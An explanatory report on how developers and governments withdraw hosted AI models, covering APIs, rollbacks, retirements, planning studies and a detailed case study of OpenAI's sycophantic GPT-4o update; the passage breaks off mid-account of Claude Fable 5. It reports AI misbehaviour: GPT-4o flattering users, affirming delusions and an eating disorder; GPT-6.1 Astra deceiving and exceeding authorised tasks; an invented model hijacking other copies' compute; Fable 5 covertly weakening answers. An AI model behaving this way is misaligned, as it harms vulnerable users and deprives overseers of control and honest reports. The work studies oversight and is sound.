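# Withdrawing hosted AI models: what rollbacks, retirements and a government-ordered shutdown show

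## What withdrawing a hosted model involves

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Everything it learned in training is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Most developers of the leading models keep the weights private, on their own servers or those of a cloud company they license, and customers use the model over the internet. A model offered this way is called a hosted model. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on hosted models.

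A hosted model's weights stay on the servers that run it, so a developer can stop offering the model without touching anything its customers own. Developers do this routinely. Anthropic, for example, retires old models to free capacity for new ones, according to its *Model deprecations*. "Withdrawal" here means ending access to a model that people already use. Whether a government could force an unwilling company to withdraw a model is a harder question, and the answer depends first on how withdrawal works.

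### The path of a request

An insurer might have used software that summarised claims letters with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic retired on 30 November 2026. Until then, the software would have sent each letter in a request to Anthropic's application programming interface (API), through which other companies' programs reach a hosted model.

The API checks the sender first. Anthropic requires every request to carry an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account. If Anthropic revokes the insurer's key, the insurer loses access and other customers are unaffected. Developers already use this check to restrict who can use sensitive models. In October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, only to approved organisations. A developer could withdraw a model the same way, by removing accounts from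 the approved list until only a few trusted ones remain.

The request must also name a model. The name `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` refers to a snapshot, a dated version whose weights do not change. An alias is a general name that the developer can point to a different snapshot at any time, redirecting traffic without any action by the customer. OpenAI's alias `chat-latest` points to the newest model available to paying ChatGPT users, and OpenAI changed the model behind it on 7 October and again on 24 November 2026.

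Anthropic's aliases have a narrower reach. In 2025 the company typically moved them to a new snapshot within a week of its release, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, and advised customers to name a fixed version in any software they relied on. But the alias `claude-sonnet-4-5` only ever covered snapshots of that one version, so when Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, it retired the alias too, and users were not moved automatically to a successor. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, even the short, undated names have been snapshots since the Claude 4.6 generation, and the company promises customers not to change the weights or configuration behind them. It would still be technically possible for a developer under orders to break that promise and send requests for one model to another.

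Once the API has accepted the key and the model name, a router picks servers that hold the weights. According to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, Amazon's and Google's clouds let customers choose between global and regional endpoints from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward. An endpoint is the address to which software sends its requests. A global endpoint routes each request to wherever the service is most available, while a regional endpoint keeps it within a stated part of the world. So a developer or its cloud partner could, in principle, close a model in one region and leave it running elsewhere. This would work poorly for cutting off the users of one country, though, because a regional endpoint determines where the computing happens, and users abroad can send requests to it. The developer would have to check its account records to work out who was sending them.

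Other software handles the text going into and out of the model. It includes safety classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and sampling logic, which picks each next piece of text from the probabilities the model computes. Anthropic changes these parts from time to time while the weights stay fixed, and tells customers to suspect such a change first if a stable model starts to behave differently. A developer can also use this software to stop a single exchange without affecting the rest of the service. For example, OpenAI runs automatic checks alongside the longer tasks of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, and these checks can halt a conversation for review.

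The servers come last, and they can't answer requests once their operator unloads the model's weights. The developer doesn't always operate them. Anthropic runs Claude on its own API, on Microsoft's Foundry and on some of the Claude services at Amazon and Google, and its retirement dates apply there. Amazon sets its own dates for Bedrock, as Google does for the version of Claude it manages. A model can therefore be gone from Anthropic's API but still available on Bedrock. These dates are for planned retirements. In an emergency, how quickly a cloud partner withdrew a model would presumably depend on its contract with the developer, or on whether a government order named the partner too.

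### Degrees of withdrawal

A developer that wants to limit a model has several options short of removing it. The smallest step is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. A new instruction might tell the model to decline a topic or to flatter its users less. The change takes effect as soon as the new text is in place, and the developer can undo it by restoring the old text. Companies that use the API generally write their own system prompts, so a change to ChatGPT's system prompt would not affect an insurer's software that uses the same model through the API.

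A filter goes further because it acts on the text regardless of the model's instructions. The developer adds a classifier or makes an existing one stricter, and the service refuses a type of request it used to answer. This change is also reversible. The filter leaves the model's abilities intact, so the protection depends on how well the classifier works.

The developer can also switch off a feature and leave the model running. Some features are minor. Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026, for example, no longer accepts three settings that let customers adjust how the model chose its words, and a request that includes one of them returns an error. Customers may have built businesses on other features, such as fine-tuning, which lets a customer train a model further on its own examples. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. In May 2026 it shut out organisations that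 had never fine-tuned a model, in July those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and in January 2027 it will shut out the rest. Models that customers have already fine-tuned keep running until OpenAI retires the model they are based on. A developer can reopen a feature for as long as it maintains the code.

A rollback replaces a newly deployed version with the one before it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. The developer must have kept the older version ready to serve. Rollbacks work most smoothly where users reach the model through an app or an alias, because the developer then chooses the version. Customers who have named the faulty snapshot in their code keep getting it until the developer also disables that name. The developer can reverse a rollback by deploying the newer version again, usually after repairs.

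Retirement ends general access to a model. It normally follows a deprecation, which is an announcement that the model will retire on a stated date. The model still works until then. Requests to a retired Claude model return a "not found" error. The automation company Make warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any automated process that called Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 would fail when it next ran, unless they had chosen another model. Retirement also removes the versions that customers have fine-tuned. A model that OpenAI has shut down no longer accepts requests through the standard API, but some customers may be able to keep using it by arranging dedicated capacity.

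Closing a service removes a way of reaching models, and sometimes everything behind it. On 26 August 2026 OpenAI shut its Assistants API, an interface for building software on its models, and directed customers to two newer interfaces. Customers had to rewrite code, but the closure did not retire a model. Closing ChatGPT would be far more drastic for the people who use it, but a company that reaches the same models through the API might not notice. The order given here is therefore rough, because a service closure can disrupt customers less than the retirement of a single model they depend on.

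Deleting the weights is the only irreversible step, and it is irreversible only if every copy is deleted, including backups and any copies that cloud partners hold. Retraining the model would be expensive and would not produce the same weights. Developers have little reason to delete a model's weights. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

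Every step before deletion can be reversed in principle, but retirement gets harder to reverse over time because the developer gives the freed servers to newer models and customers rewrite their software around a replacement. A revived model might also behave a little differently than before, since the classifiers and sampling logic around it will have changed.

The developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, can stop hosting it and take down the official download. Copies that people have already made will keep working, and the developer cannot withdraw them.

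A developer can withdraw a hosted model only while its weights are secure from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first large phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve the model's alignment with human intentions.

### Withdrawing and withholding

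A developer can also withhold a model, which means deciding not to release it. News reports often describe withholding in the same terms as withdrawal, such as "pausing" or "pulling the plug". OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a month before its planned launch, after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor and a tendency to exceed the tasks it was authorised to do, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Anthropic is also withholding some new frontier models from general release until its systems against misuse improve, a pause that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed on 30 November 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

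Withholding a model can be expensive for its developer, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays", Scripps News reported. But it breaks no customer's software, because no customer has yet built anything on the model. Withdrawing a model also burdens people who had no say in the decision, and they may object. Companies' willingness to hold models back is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone could take a model away from its users.

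The difference matters for public policy because a government may have one power and lack the other. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that releases of frontier models should be "blocked or reversed" if the models do not meet high safety standards, and that the government should have the power to block deployment after independent testing. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that in November 2026 he again called for "blocking the training or deployment" of models whose capabilities outrun their safeguards. These are proposals from the head of a company that the rules would bind. In the agreement they had signed with President Donald Trump, Anthropic and other leading developers committed to police themselves.

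If government testers can examine a model but cannot block its release, the remaining safeguard is the power to remove it afterwards. That power is less useful the harder removal is. Even a government that could block releases would need it, because tests will miss some dangers. Amodei brings up the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. With a hosted model, the evidence for removing it may emerge only after thousands of businesses rely on it.

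### Five measures for comparing cases

Past withdrawals differ so much in scale and motive that a plain list of them would prove little. Five measures make them comparable.

Speed here means the time between the decision or order to withdraw a model and the moment when ordinary requests stop reaching it. The notice period before a planned retirement doesn't measure this, because developers set it for their customers' convenience. A model that takes months to retire on schedule might take minutes to switch off. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice than usual when there are safety or compliance concerns.

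Completeness is the extent to which a withdrawal ends access to the model. Approved accounts, users of a partner's cloud and customers with dedicated capacity may keep access even when the provider says the model is "offline". If the model is dangerous, these exceptions could matter more than the public shutdown, because closing a chatbot to the public does little to reduce the danger if the users most able to misuse the model can still reach it through the API.

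How much a withdrawal disrupts customers depends largely on whether a substitute is available. Developers usually recommend a replacement when they retire a model, but switching can require more than changing the model name. For example, GPT-6 Astra does not accept some settings that customers used with earlier models, and customers whose software lets the model call outside tools must use a particular interface. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through both models and compare the answers, delay and cost before they switch, but an emergency would leave no time for these tests. A substitute may also share the fault that prompted the withdrawal, particularly if it comes from the same developer and has similar abilities.

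How much a withdrawal shows about government power depends partly on whether the developer was willing. A company that rolls back its own faulty update has good reason to act fast and to be truthful about what it did. In a compelled withdrawal, which a public authority orders, the company may comply, go to court or obey as narrowly as it can. The order that took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 is therefore a closer test of government power than voluntary retirements are.

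The last measure is whether the withdrawal lasted. A suspension of a few days may be enough to repair a filter, but it would not remove a danger that lies in the model's abilities unless the developer found a way to control them before the model came back. Models do return, because customers demand them, the developer fixes the fault, or the authority that ordered the withdrawal changes its mind, but only fixing the fault makes the model safer.

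## What planning studies predict about pulling a deployed model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a detailed early plan for withdrawing a dangerous model. The researchers assumed that testing before release will miss some dangers. People may misuse a model in ways nobody foresaw, or users may find ways to make it more capable after release. The plan covers only hosted models.

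### Stages and corrections

O'Brien and colleagues borrowed a four-stage process from cybersecurity. In the preparation stage, the developer works out what could go wrong, decides which signs should trigger a response and names the people who may order it. It also agrees fallbacks with customers who could not safely lose the service, such as an older model, simpler software or human staff. In the monitoring stage, it watches for these signs and passes serious cases to decision-makers. In the execution stage, it contains the harm, for example by disabling an account, and then fixes the cause. Meanwhile, it alerts the authorities and moves critical customers to their fallbacks. In the recovery stage, it tests the repaired model, decides whether to restore it and reviews what went wrong.

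The developer can use five kinds of correction, alone or together: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. If someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the plan's suggested response is an emergency meeting, after which only safety-critical customers keep the model and everyone else goes back to the previous generation until the developer has a fix. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering answers, and a high one for shutdown.

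In an invented example from a planning study, a model starts giving irrelevant answers shortly after one in the morning. To get more computing power, a copy of the model that was asked to develop a universal antiviral drug has hijacked requests meant for other copies. Once users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential users. By five o'clock the night team has concluded that there was a hack, but it doesn't know the cause. Senior executives are asleep, so the team's leader follows the playbook and shuts the model down completely. The team establishes only afterwards that the model itself was responsible. Before bringing back an older model, the company checks whether that model could do the same thing. In another of the study's examples, a company cuts off even its approved customers, because attackers could break into their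 accounts.

### Obstacles and advice

Some of the obstacles that O'Brien and colleagues name are technical. Developers must pick out signs of danger from an enormous amount of use, and staff who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them. Slow harms, such as job losses in a critical industry, may never look like an incident, and fast ones may leave no time for a human decision. In 2012, a software fault at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it $440 million in under an hour.

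The commercial obstacles more directly affect whether a developer would act. A shutdown can break customers' applications and drive those customers to a competitor, and the developer may face legal claims if its contracts don't allow one. A cautious company can therefore lose business to a less cautious rival. O'Brien and colleagues expected the pressure against withdrawal to grow as more people adopted a model and used it for more sensitive work.

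O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to keep control of access to their models, even when a partner company holds a copy of the weights, and to give a dedicated team responsibility for emergencies. Contracts should state that the developer may restrict or remove a model, and should require customers in critical industries to maintain a fallback. Guarantees of uninterrupted service should include exceptions for emergencies, so that they don't put pressure on a developer to restore a dangerous model. They also suggested that developers could pool the cost of withdrawals, as shipowners share large losses through mutual insurance clubs.

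O'Brien and colleagues propose a framework but don't test it. They made up all three incidents they work through, and the companies in them have staff on watch and are willing to act. The paper doesn't settle what damage pulling a model would do in practice or recommend who should have the authority to order it.

### Later work

Some later proposals give government a larger role. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring developers to prepare a "national security case" before releasing a model. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Chinese standards committee issued guidelines in September 2025 that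 divide the response to AI emergencies into four stages much like those of the 2023 framework. The paper's main proposal, that developers commit in advance to safety measures for dangerous capabilities, concerns prevention and monitoring more than response.

Procedures for withdrawing a deployed model still need testing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for playbooks on when to revoke API access or roll back a model, and for exercises to validate them before companies adopt them widely. *Beyond Training* (2026) divides an off-switch into four documented procedures: limiting use, suspending a customer, retiring a model version with notice, and terminating the whole platform in a catastrophe. Companies use the first three in ordinary business, so experience with them is weak evidence about how the fourth would work. Developers' own policies can also be vague about when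 they would withdraw a model completely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one policy that allows for full removal from the market "as a last resort" without specifying what would trigger it.

In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Perez (2026) makes a more basic criticism. Perez argues that stopping an AI system is a legal and institutional practice, and that talk of a "kill switch" obscures the difficult parts, which are giving someone the authority to stop the system and setting rules for what evidence is enough and whose knowledge counts. The 2023 framework details the available measures but largely leaves the question of authority to others.

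Perez also had two language models from rival companies classify incidents from a public database of AI harms. He found that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept. Some harms, such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, could have been stopped but weren't. In most of these cases, someone was able to intervene but nobody had clear legal authority to do so. This finding is less reliable, because the two models' classifications matched in only about 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible, compared with about 80% on what, if anything, had stopped the system. The database also includes robots and driverless cars, so it is indirect evidence about hosted models.

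### Age and dependence

In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described the dilemma that Amodei raises and called it the "dilemma of control". He argued that a technology is easy to change before its harms are known, but by the time they are clear, people rely on it so heavily that change is slow and expensive. He attributed this inflexibility to entrenchment, competition, long lead times and scale. He doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, so he recommended favoring decisions that people can later reverse or correct. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, describes a political side to the dilemma, in which interest groups form around a technology and obstruct later attempts to control it.

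A model's age can affect how willing a company is to withdraw it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it produced false statements. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for many other applications to depend on it. They worry that companies would be less willing to withdraw models that more applications depend on.

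Stopping an established model may also be dangerous in itself. Perez contrasts an escalator, which anyone can usually stop safely, with a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the release that operators want to prevent. A new chatbot is more like the escalator, but a model that runs inside emergency services software may be more like the plant, and its developer might need to move users off it in stages.

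The dilemma fits models imperfectly, though, because Collingridge was writing about whole technologies and a single model is one version of a product. A business that depends heavily on language models may hardly depend on any particular one if another can do the same work. Popular models also reach so many people at once that some faults appear within days, while withdrawal is still easy. The dilemma is most serious for dangers that emerge late, for example when someone discovers a technique that makes an old model much more capable.

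### A comparison with invented numbers

Whether a withdrawal is worth its cost depends on the harm it avoids and the losses it causes. The daily loss is the number of users, times the share without an adequate substitute, times the value that each of them loses per day. There is also the one-off cost of switching to a replacement. A withdrawal is worthwhile if:

harm avoided per day × days > (users × share without a substitute × value lost per day × days) + switching costs

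The figures below are invented. Each model has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a $500 billion accident, so withdrawing either one avoids an expected $500,000 of harm a day.

| Invented figures | Model three days old | Model embedded for 18 months |
|---|---:|---:|
| Users | 5 million | 20 million |
| Share without an adequate substitute | 2% | 15% |
| Value each of them loses per day | $1 | $2 |
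| Total loss per day | $100,000 | $6 million |
| One-off switching costs | $500,000 | $60 million |
| Cost of a 30-day withdrawal | $3.5 million | $240 million |
| Harm avoided in 30 days | $15 million | $15 million |

Withdrawing the new model for 30 days prevents about four times as much harm as it causes. Withdrawing the older one causes 16 times as much harm as it prevents, and the two would be equal only if the daily chance of the accident were 16 in a million instead of one in a million. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to tell those two figures apart, so people who disagree about the risk could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the older model.

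Much of the difference comes from substitutes. If a close substitute cut the share of the older model's users left stranded from 15% to 2%, the daily loss would fall from $6 million to $800,000. But people who misuse a model can move to a substitute too. If four-fifths of the danger from the new model moved to a rival model, withdrawing the new model for 30 days would avoid only $3 million of harm and cost $3.5 million.

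The formula assumes a constant daily loss, which exaggerates the losses from a long withdrawal because customers adapt. It also leaves out users who are attached to one chatbot's manner, for whom an equally capable model may not be an adequate substitute. Its use of an average hides the worst cases, since people could die in some industries if a model were shut down. Exempting those customers would protect them but leave part of the danger in place. Researchers can measure switching costs more easily than the chance of a catastrophe.

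### Why voluntary withdrawals may look too easy

A developer making the same calculation for itself would count its own lost revenue in full, but much of the benefit of avoiding harm would go to other people. It is therefore most likely to withdraw a model when doing so would lose it little revenue, such as soon after release or when an older version is ready to take over. This creates selection bias, because the withdrawals available for study differ systematically from the ones that matter. If developers withdraw only the models they can easily do without and keep the rest running, their past withdrawals will make it seem easier than it is to remove a model against its developer's wishes.

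*What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of responses to AI harms, gives some support to this. Companies led 97 of the content removals and product recalls in the study, while regulators led 20. These actions typically dealt with a specific source of harm and left the wider system in place. The study can't show how often companies considered removing a whole product and decided against it, because such decisions rarely become public.

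The bias probably affects estimates of cost more than estimates of speed. Unloading a model from its servers takes about the same time no matter who orders it, and a company facing penalties might act faster than one acting voluntarily. But an unwilling company might resist, and officials may know less than the developer about which customers would be hurt.

A government order to withdraw a model removes the competitive disadvantage of doing so only if it binds rivals too. If competitors can keep similar models online, customers will leave just as they would after a voluntary withdrawal. The June 2026 order covered only Anthropic's models, and the company said that their risks were no different from those of models already on the market, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. If Anthropic was right, users intent on harm could also have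 moved to those models.

An order covering every comparable model would deal with both problems, but it would also remove the substitutes that make a withdrawal bearable. A government may have to choose between a narrow order that is easy to get around and a broad one that works better but is much harder on users.

### Four predictions

Actual withdrawals can test four predictions that follow from these arguments.

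1. Removal is technically quick. Once someone with authority decides to withdraw a model, ordinary requests should stop within hours. A withdrawal that took days for technical reasons would count against this.

2. The cost of removal rises with a model's age and with its users' attachment to it. If an old and popular model disappeared with little disruption, the prediction would be in trouble unless a close substitute explained the result.

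3. Developers prefer partial measures. They should try filters, restrictions or a rollback before removing a model altogether, even when the partial measure leaves some of the danger in place.

4. Voluntary withdrawals look easier than compelled ones. An ordered withdrawal that was as fast, complete and cheap as a developer's own would be evidence against this, provided that the two models were of similar age and had similar substitutes.

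## Emergency rollbacks: the sycophantic GPT-4o update and similar cases

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and removed the update within a week because it made the chatbot flatter users and endorse almost anything they wrote. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and reporters later interviewed its employees, so there is enough detail to check the predictions about speed and partial measures.

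### How the update made ChatGPT sycophantic

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to put the user's approval ahead of the truth or the user's own interests. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in how people judge answers, so that its answers seem better without actually improving. Flattery is the most obvious form, but the April update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

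Some of the results were comic. VentureBeat (2025) described a user who proposed selling excrement on a stick as a joke gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. Others were more worrying. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, the company takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The choice and weighting of these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

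For the April update, OpenAI added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

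### Why OpenAI released it

Most of the checks before launch came out well. The update did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, including those about behaviour, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that OpenAI tested several candidates and that the winner, known internally as HH, made users more likely to return each day. The team that ran ChatGPT had come to treat this return rate as an important measure of success.

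Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk with each new version and judge how it feels to use, were less happy with the model and reported that it seemed slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But the employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to praise users and prolong conversations, and had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had a clearer warning than its own account suggests.

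OpenAI's launch checks did not include a sycophancy test, although its published rules for model behaviour already prohibited flattery. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Without such a test, OpenAI's managers had to weigh favourable figures against the unease of a few colleagues, and they relied on the figures. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test may have misled OpenAI because of how people respond to praise. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025), guessed that a flattering answer usually wins when people compare two answers side by side, but that users come to hate constant flattery. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI likewise blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

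### The rollback, day by day

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. That day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o had improved in "both intelligence and personality". Less than ten minutes later, a user complained about the model's "yes-man" manner, according to Briefly's *OpenAI undoes its glaze-heavy ChatGPT update*. Altman conceded that the model "glazes too much" ("glazing" is slang for excessive praise) and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

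Over the weekend, OpenAI monitored how people were using the new version while users posted screenshots of its answers. In one that Nolan described, a user claimed to feel like a god and a prophet, and ChatGPT enthusiastically encouraged them. Altman called the latest updates "too sycophant-y and annoying" in a comment which CTV News dates to Sunday 27 April. OpenAI decided the same day to remove HH.

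Late that night the company made its first correction, a change to ChatGPT's system prompt. The software developer Willison (2025) published both versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The company had replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the original prompt had unintended effects and that the company had found an "antidote".

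McLaughlin's diagnosis was wrong. OpenAI later confirmed that the instruction to match the user's vibe had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that training puts sycophancy in a model's weights, so a new instruction can't simply turn it off. VentureBeat reported that Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, also considered system prompts too blunt a tool for this.

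A rollback works even if the developer has misunderstood the fault. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, the same day its staff met to work out what had gone wrong with the new one. On Tuesday Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and he hoped to finish it for paying users later that day. OpenAI did not say why free users came first. It published its first account of the problem on Tuesday and a much fuller one on Friday 2 May.

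The full rollback took about 24 hours, which OpenAI attributed to the need to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. OpenAI probably had to move users in stages, because a server can't answer questions while it loads different weights, and the other servers have to handle its traffic. A developer that only wanted to switch a model off could skip most of this work, so 24 hours is a better estimate for replacing a model than for shutting one down.

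About two days passed between the decision on Sunday and the expected end of the rollback on Tuesday. This is slower than predicted, since ordinary requests were supposed to stop within hours, although the new system prompt had already reduced the harm by Monday. The case fits the prediction about partial measures better, because OpenAI changed the system prompt before it replaced the model.

OpenAI's two accounts cover only ChatGPT. The Decoder reported that the API alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` always pointed to the model then in use in ChatGPT. Companies whose software used that alias presumably received the faulty update and then the rollback without doing anything. Customers who had specified a dated snapshot of GPT-4o would have noticed neither change.

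### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. After the rollback, a CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god, and it replied that no evidence supports the idea that any human is literally a god (CNN, 2025). This is weak evidence that the sycophancy was gone, because it was a single exchange and a question invites less agreement than a claim.

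Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that OpenAI restored a version it knew to be somewhat sycophantic, and that hundreds of millions of people used it. This version, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained about. An older version might have flattered users less, but OpenAI chose GG to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

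The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reporters, Hill and Valentino-DeVries, don't divide these cases by version, so their reporting doesn't show how many involved the April update, which was available for only a few days. They report that ChatGPT kept reinforcing some users' delusions through the spring and summer. In August OpenAI introduced a new default model, GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

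How much a rollback helps depends on the version it restores. OpenAI removed the worst of the problem within days because it had a less sycophantic version ready, but the better replacement took more than three months. If the danger had come from an ability that every recent version shared, going back one version would have done little.

### How many people the update reached

OpenAI gave ChatGPT's audience at the time as 500 million people a week. The update was fully deployed from Friday 25 April, and the company softened its effects late on Sunday, which leaves about three days of full exposure. If each weekly user opened ChatGPT on only one day, and these visits were spread evenly over the week, the update would have reached three-sevenths of them:

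500 million × 3/7 ≈ 214 million people

A reasonable estimate is that the update reached between about 210 million and 500 million people. The upper figure assumes that all 500 million used ChatGPT every day.

The estimate is rough. OpenAI's figure is a round number for a typical week and includes people who chose a model other than GPT-4o. People may also use ChatGPT less at weekends, which would lower the total. Counting the A/B test, the first day of the release and any software that used the API alias, all of which the calculation leaves out, would raise it.

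More importantly, it counts people who could have encountered the fault, and most of them probably came to no harm. An unneeded compliment in a reply about converting a recipe, for example, mattered little. The update was most dangerous for people who were already unwell. In a sample of conversations from several months later, when a different model was the default, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. If the same share applied in April, between 150,000 and 350,000 of the people exposed would have shown such signs. These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms, but they suggest that a fault lasting only a weekend can reach a very large number of vulnerable people.

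OpenAI could have reduced the exposure by releasing the update more slowly. The company expanded the release from a small test group to all of ChatGPT's users in about two days, then needed most of the following weekend to be sure that something was wrong. If it had held the release at 5% of users over that weekend, the upper estimate of people exposed would have been 25 million.

### Changes to OpenAI's release process

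In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, give more weight to the opinions of people who try a model by hand, and let volunteers try some updates before general release. The company had expected this update to be subtle and had published few details about it, so it promised to announce even small changes and explain their known limitations.

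Willison, who had found OpenAI's first account thin, compared the second to a good engineering report on a service failure. But OpenAI is an interested party, and the dispute over what the testers had flagged is another reason to read its account with some caution. Its later conduct offers some support for its promises. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of the model's behaviour in internal tests, although the faults found there, deception and exceeding authorised tasks, are much more serious than flattery.

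The changes mainly make a bad update less likely to reach the public and do little to speed up its removal. OpenAI acknowledged that its tests would not catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, so it will presumably need to roll back models again.

### Why this rollback was easy

OpenAI had advantages that a government ordering a model's removal might not have. It had kept the previous version and controlled which version ChatGPT users received. The update was also only a few days old, so hardly anyone could have built a product or a working routine around it.

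The fault was also easy to see. Users could post one absurd answer, and readers understood the problem. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that studies the risks of advanced AI, told his followers that people were discussing sycophancy only because GPT-4o was so bad at it, VentureBeat reported. He expected future models to flatter people in ways that are harder to detect. A model that subtly manipulated its users might stay in service for months.

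OpenAI also wanted to remove the update, which had publicly embarrassed its chief executive and behaved in ways that the company's own rules prohibited. The company gave up a version, HH, that had brought test users back more often, but it kept all of its users and could continue to sell the same service. The rollback therefore fits the selection bias expected among voluntary withdrawals.

Most of the users who spoke up welcomed the rollback, though some were sorry to lose the update. Jang said some people had liked its outgoing, emoji-filled style and found it inspiring for brainstorming and design. These users had known the update for only a few days, and they still had a version of GPT-4o with much the same abilities and a similar manner. The reaction was very different when OpenAI later tried to remove GPT-4o itself.

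The episode may also have encouraged some businesses to protect themselves against sudden changes. VentureBeat suggested that companies might move to open-weight models, which a supplier can't change overnight. But the supplier also couldn't roll back such a model if it turned out to be dangerous.

### Reversals at Meta, Anthropic and Google

Other developers have reversed decisions about new AI products just as quickly. On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, a model that generates pictures. One feature let users name a public Instagram account in a request and have the model use that account's photos as a reference. According to *Meta removes controversial AI image feature from Instagram days after launch* (Arora, 2026), Meta had included adults' public accounts unless their owners changed a setting, and Instagram didn't tell people when someone used their photos. Privacy groups and the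 actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected, and Meta removed the feature days after launch.

Meta announced the function's removal on 10 July, a little over three days after the launch, according to the dates and times in its *Introducing Muse Image* (2026). Meta removed only the ability to refer to other people's accounts, although some reports gave the impression that Muse Image itself had disappeared from Instagram. The model continued to run in the Meta AI app, in WhatsApp and in effects for Instagram Stories. The removal did not affect pictures that users had already downloaded or shared.

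Anthropic's reversal concerned a safety measure in Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. The service openly passed requests about certain cybersecurity and biology topics to a less powerful model, Claude Opus 4.8. But when users asked about building frontier language models, such as how to design the systems that train them, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers without telling them. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had described this in the model's system card, a 319-page document about its safety, and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

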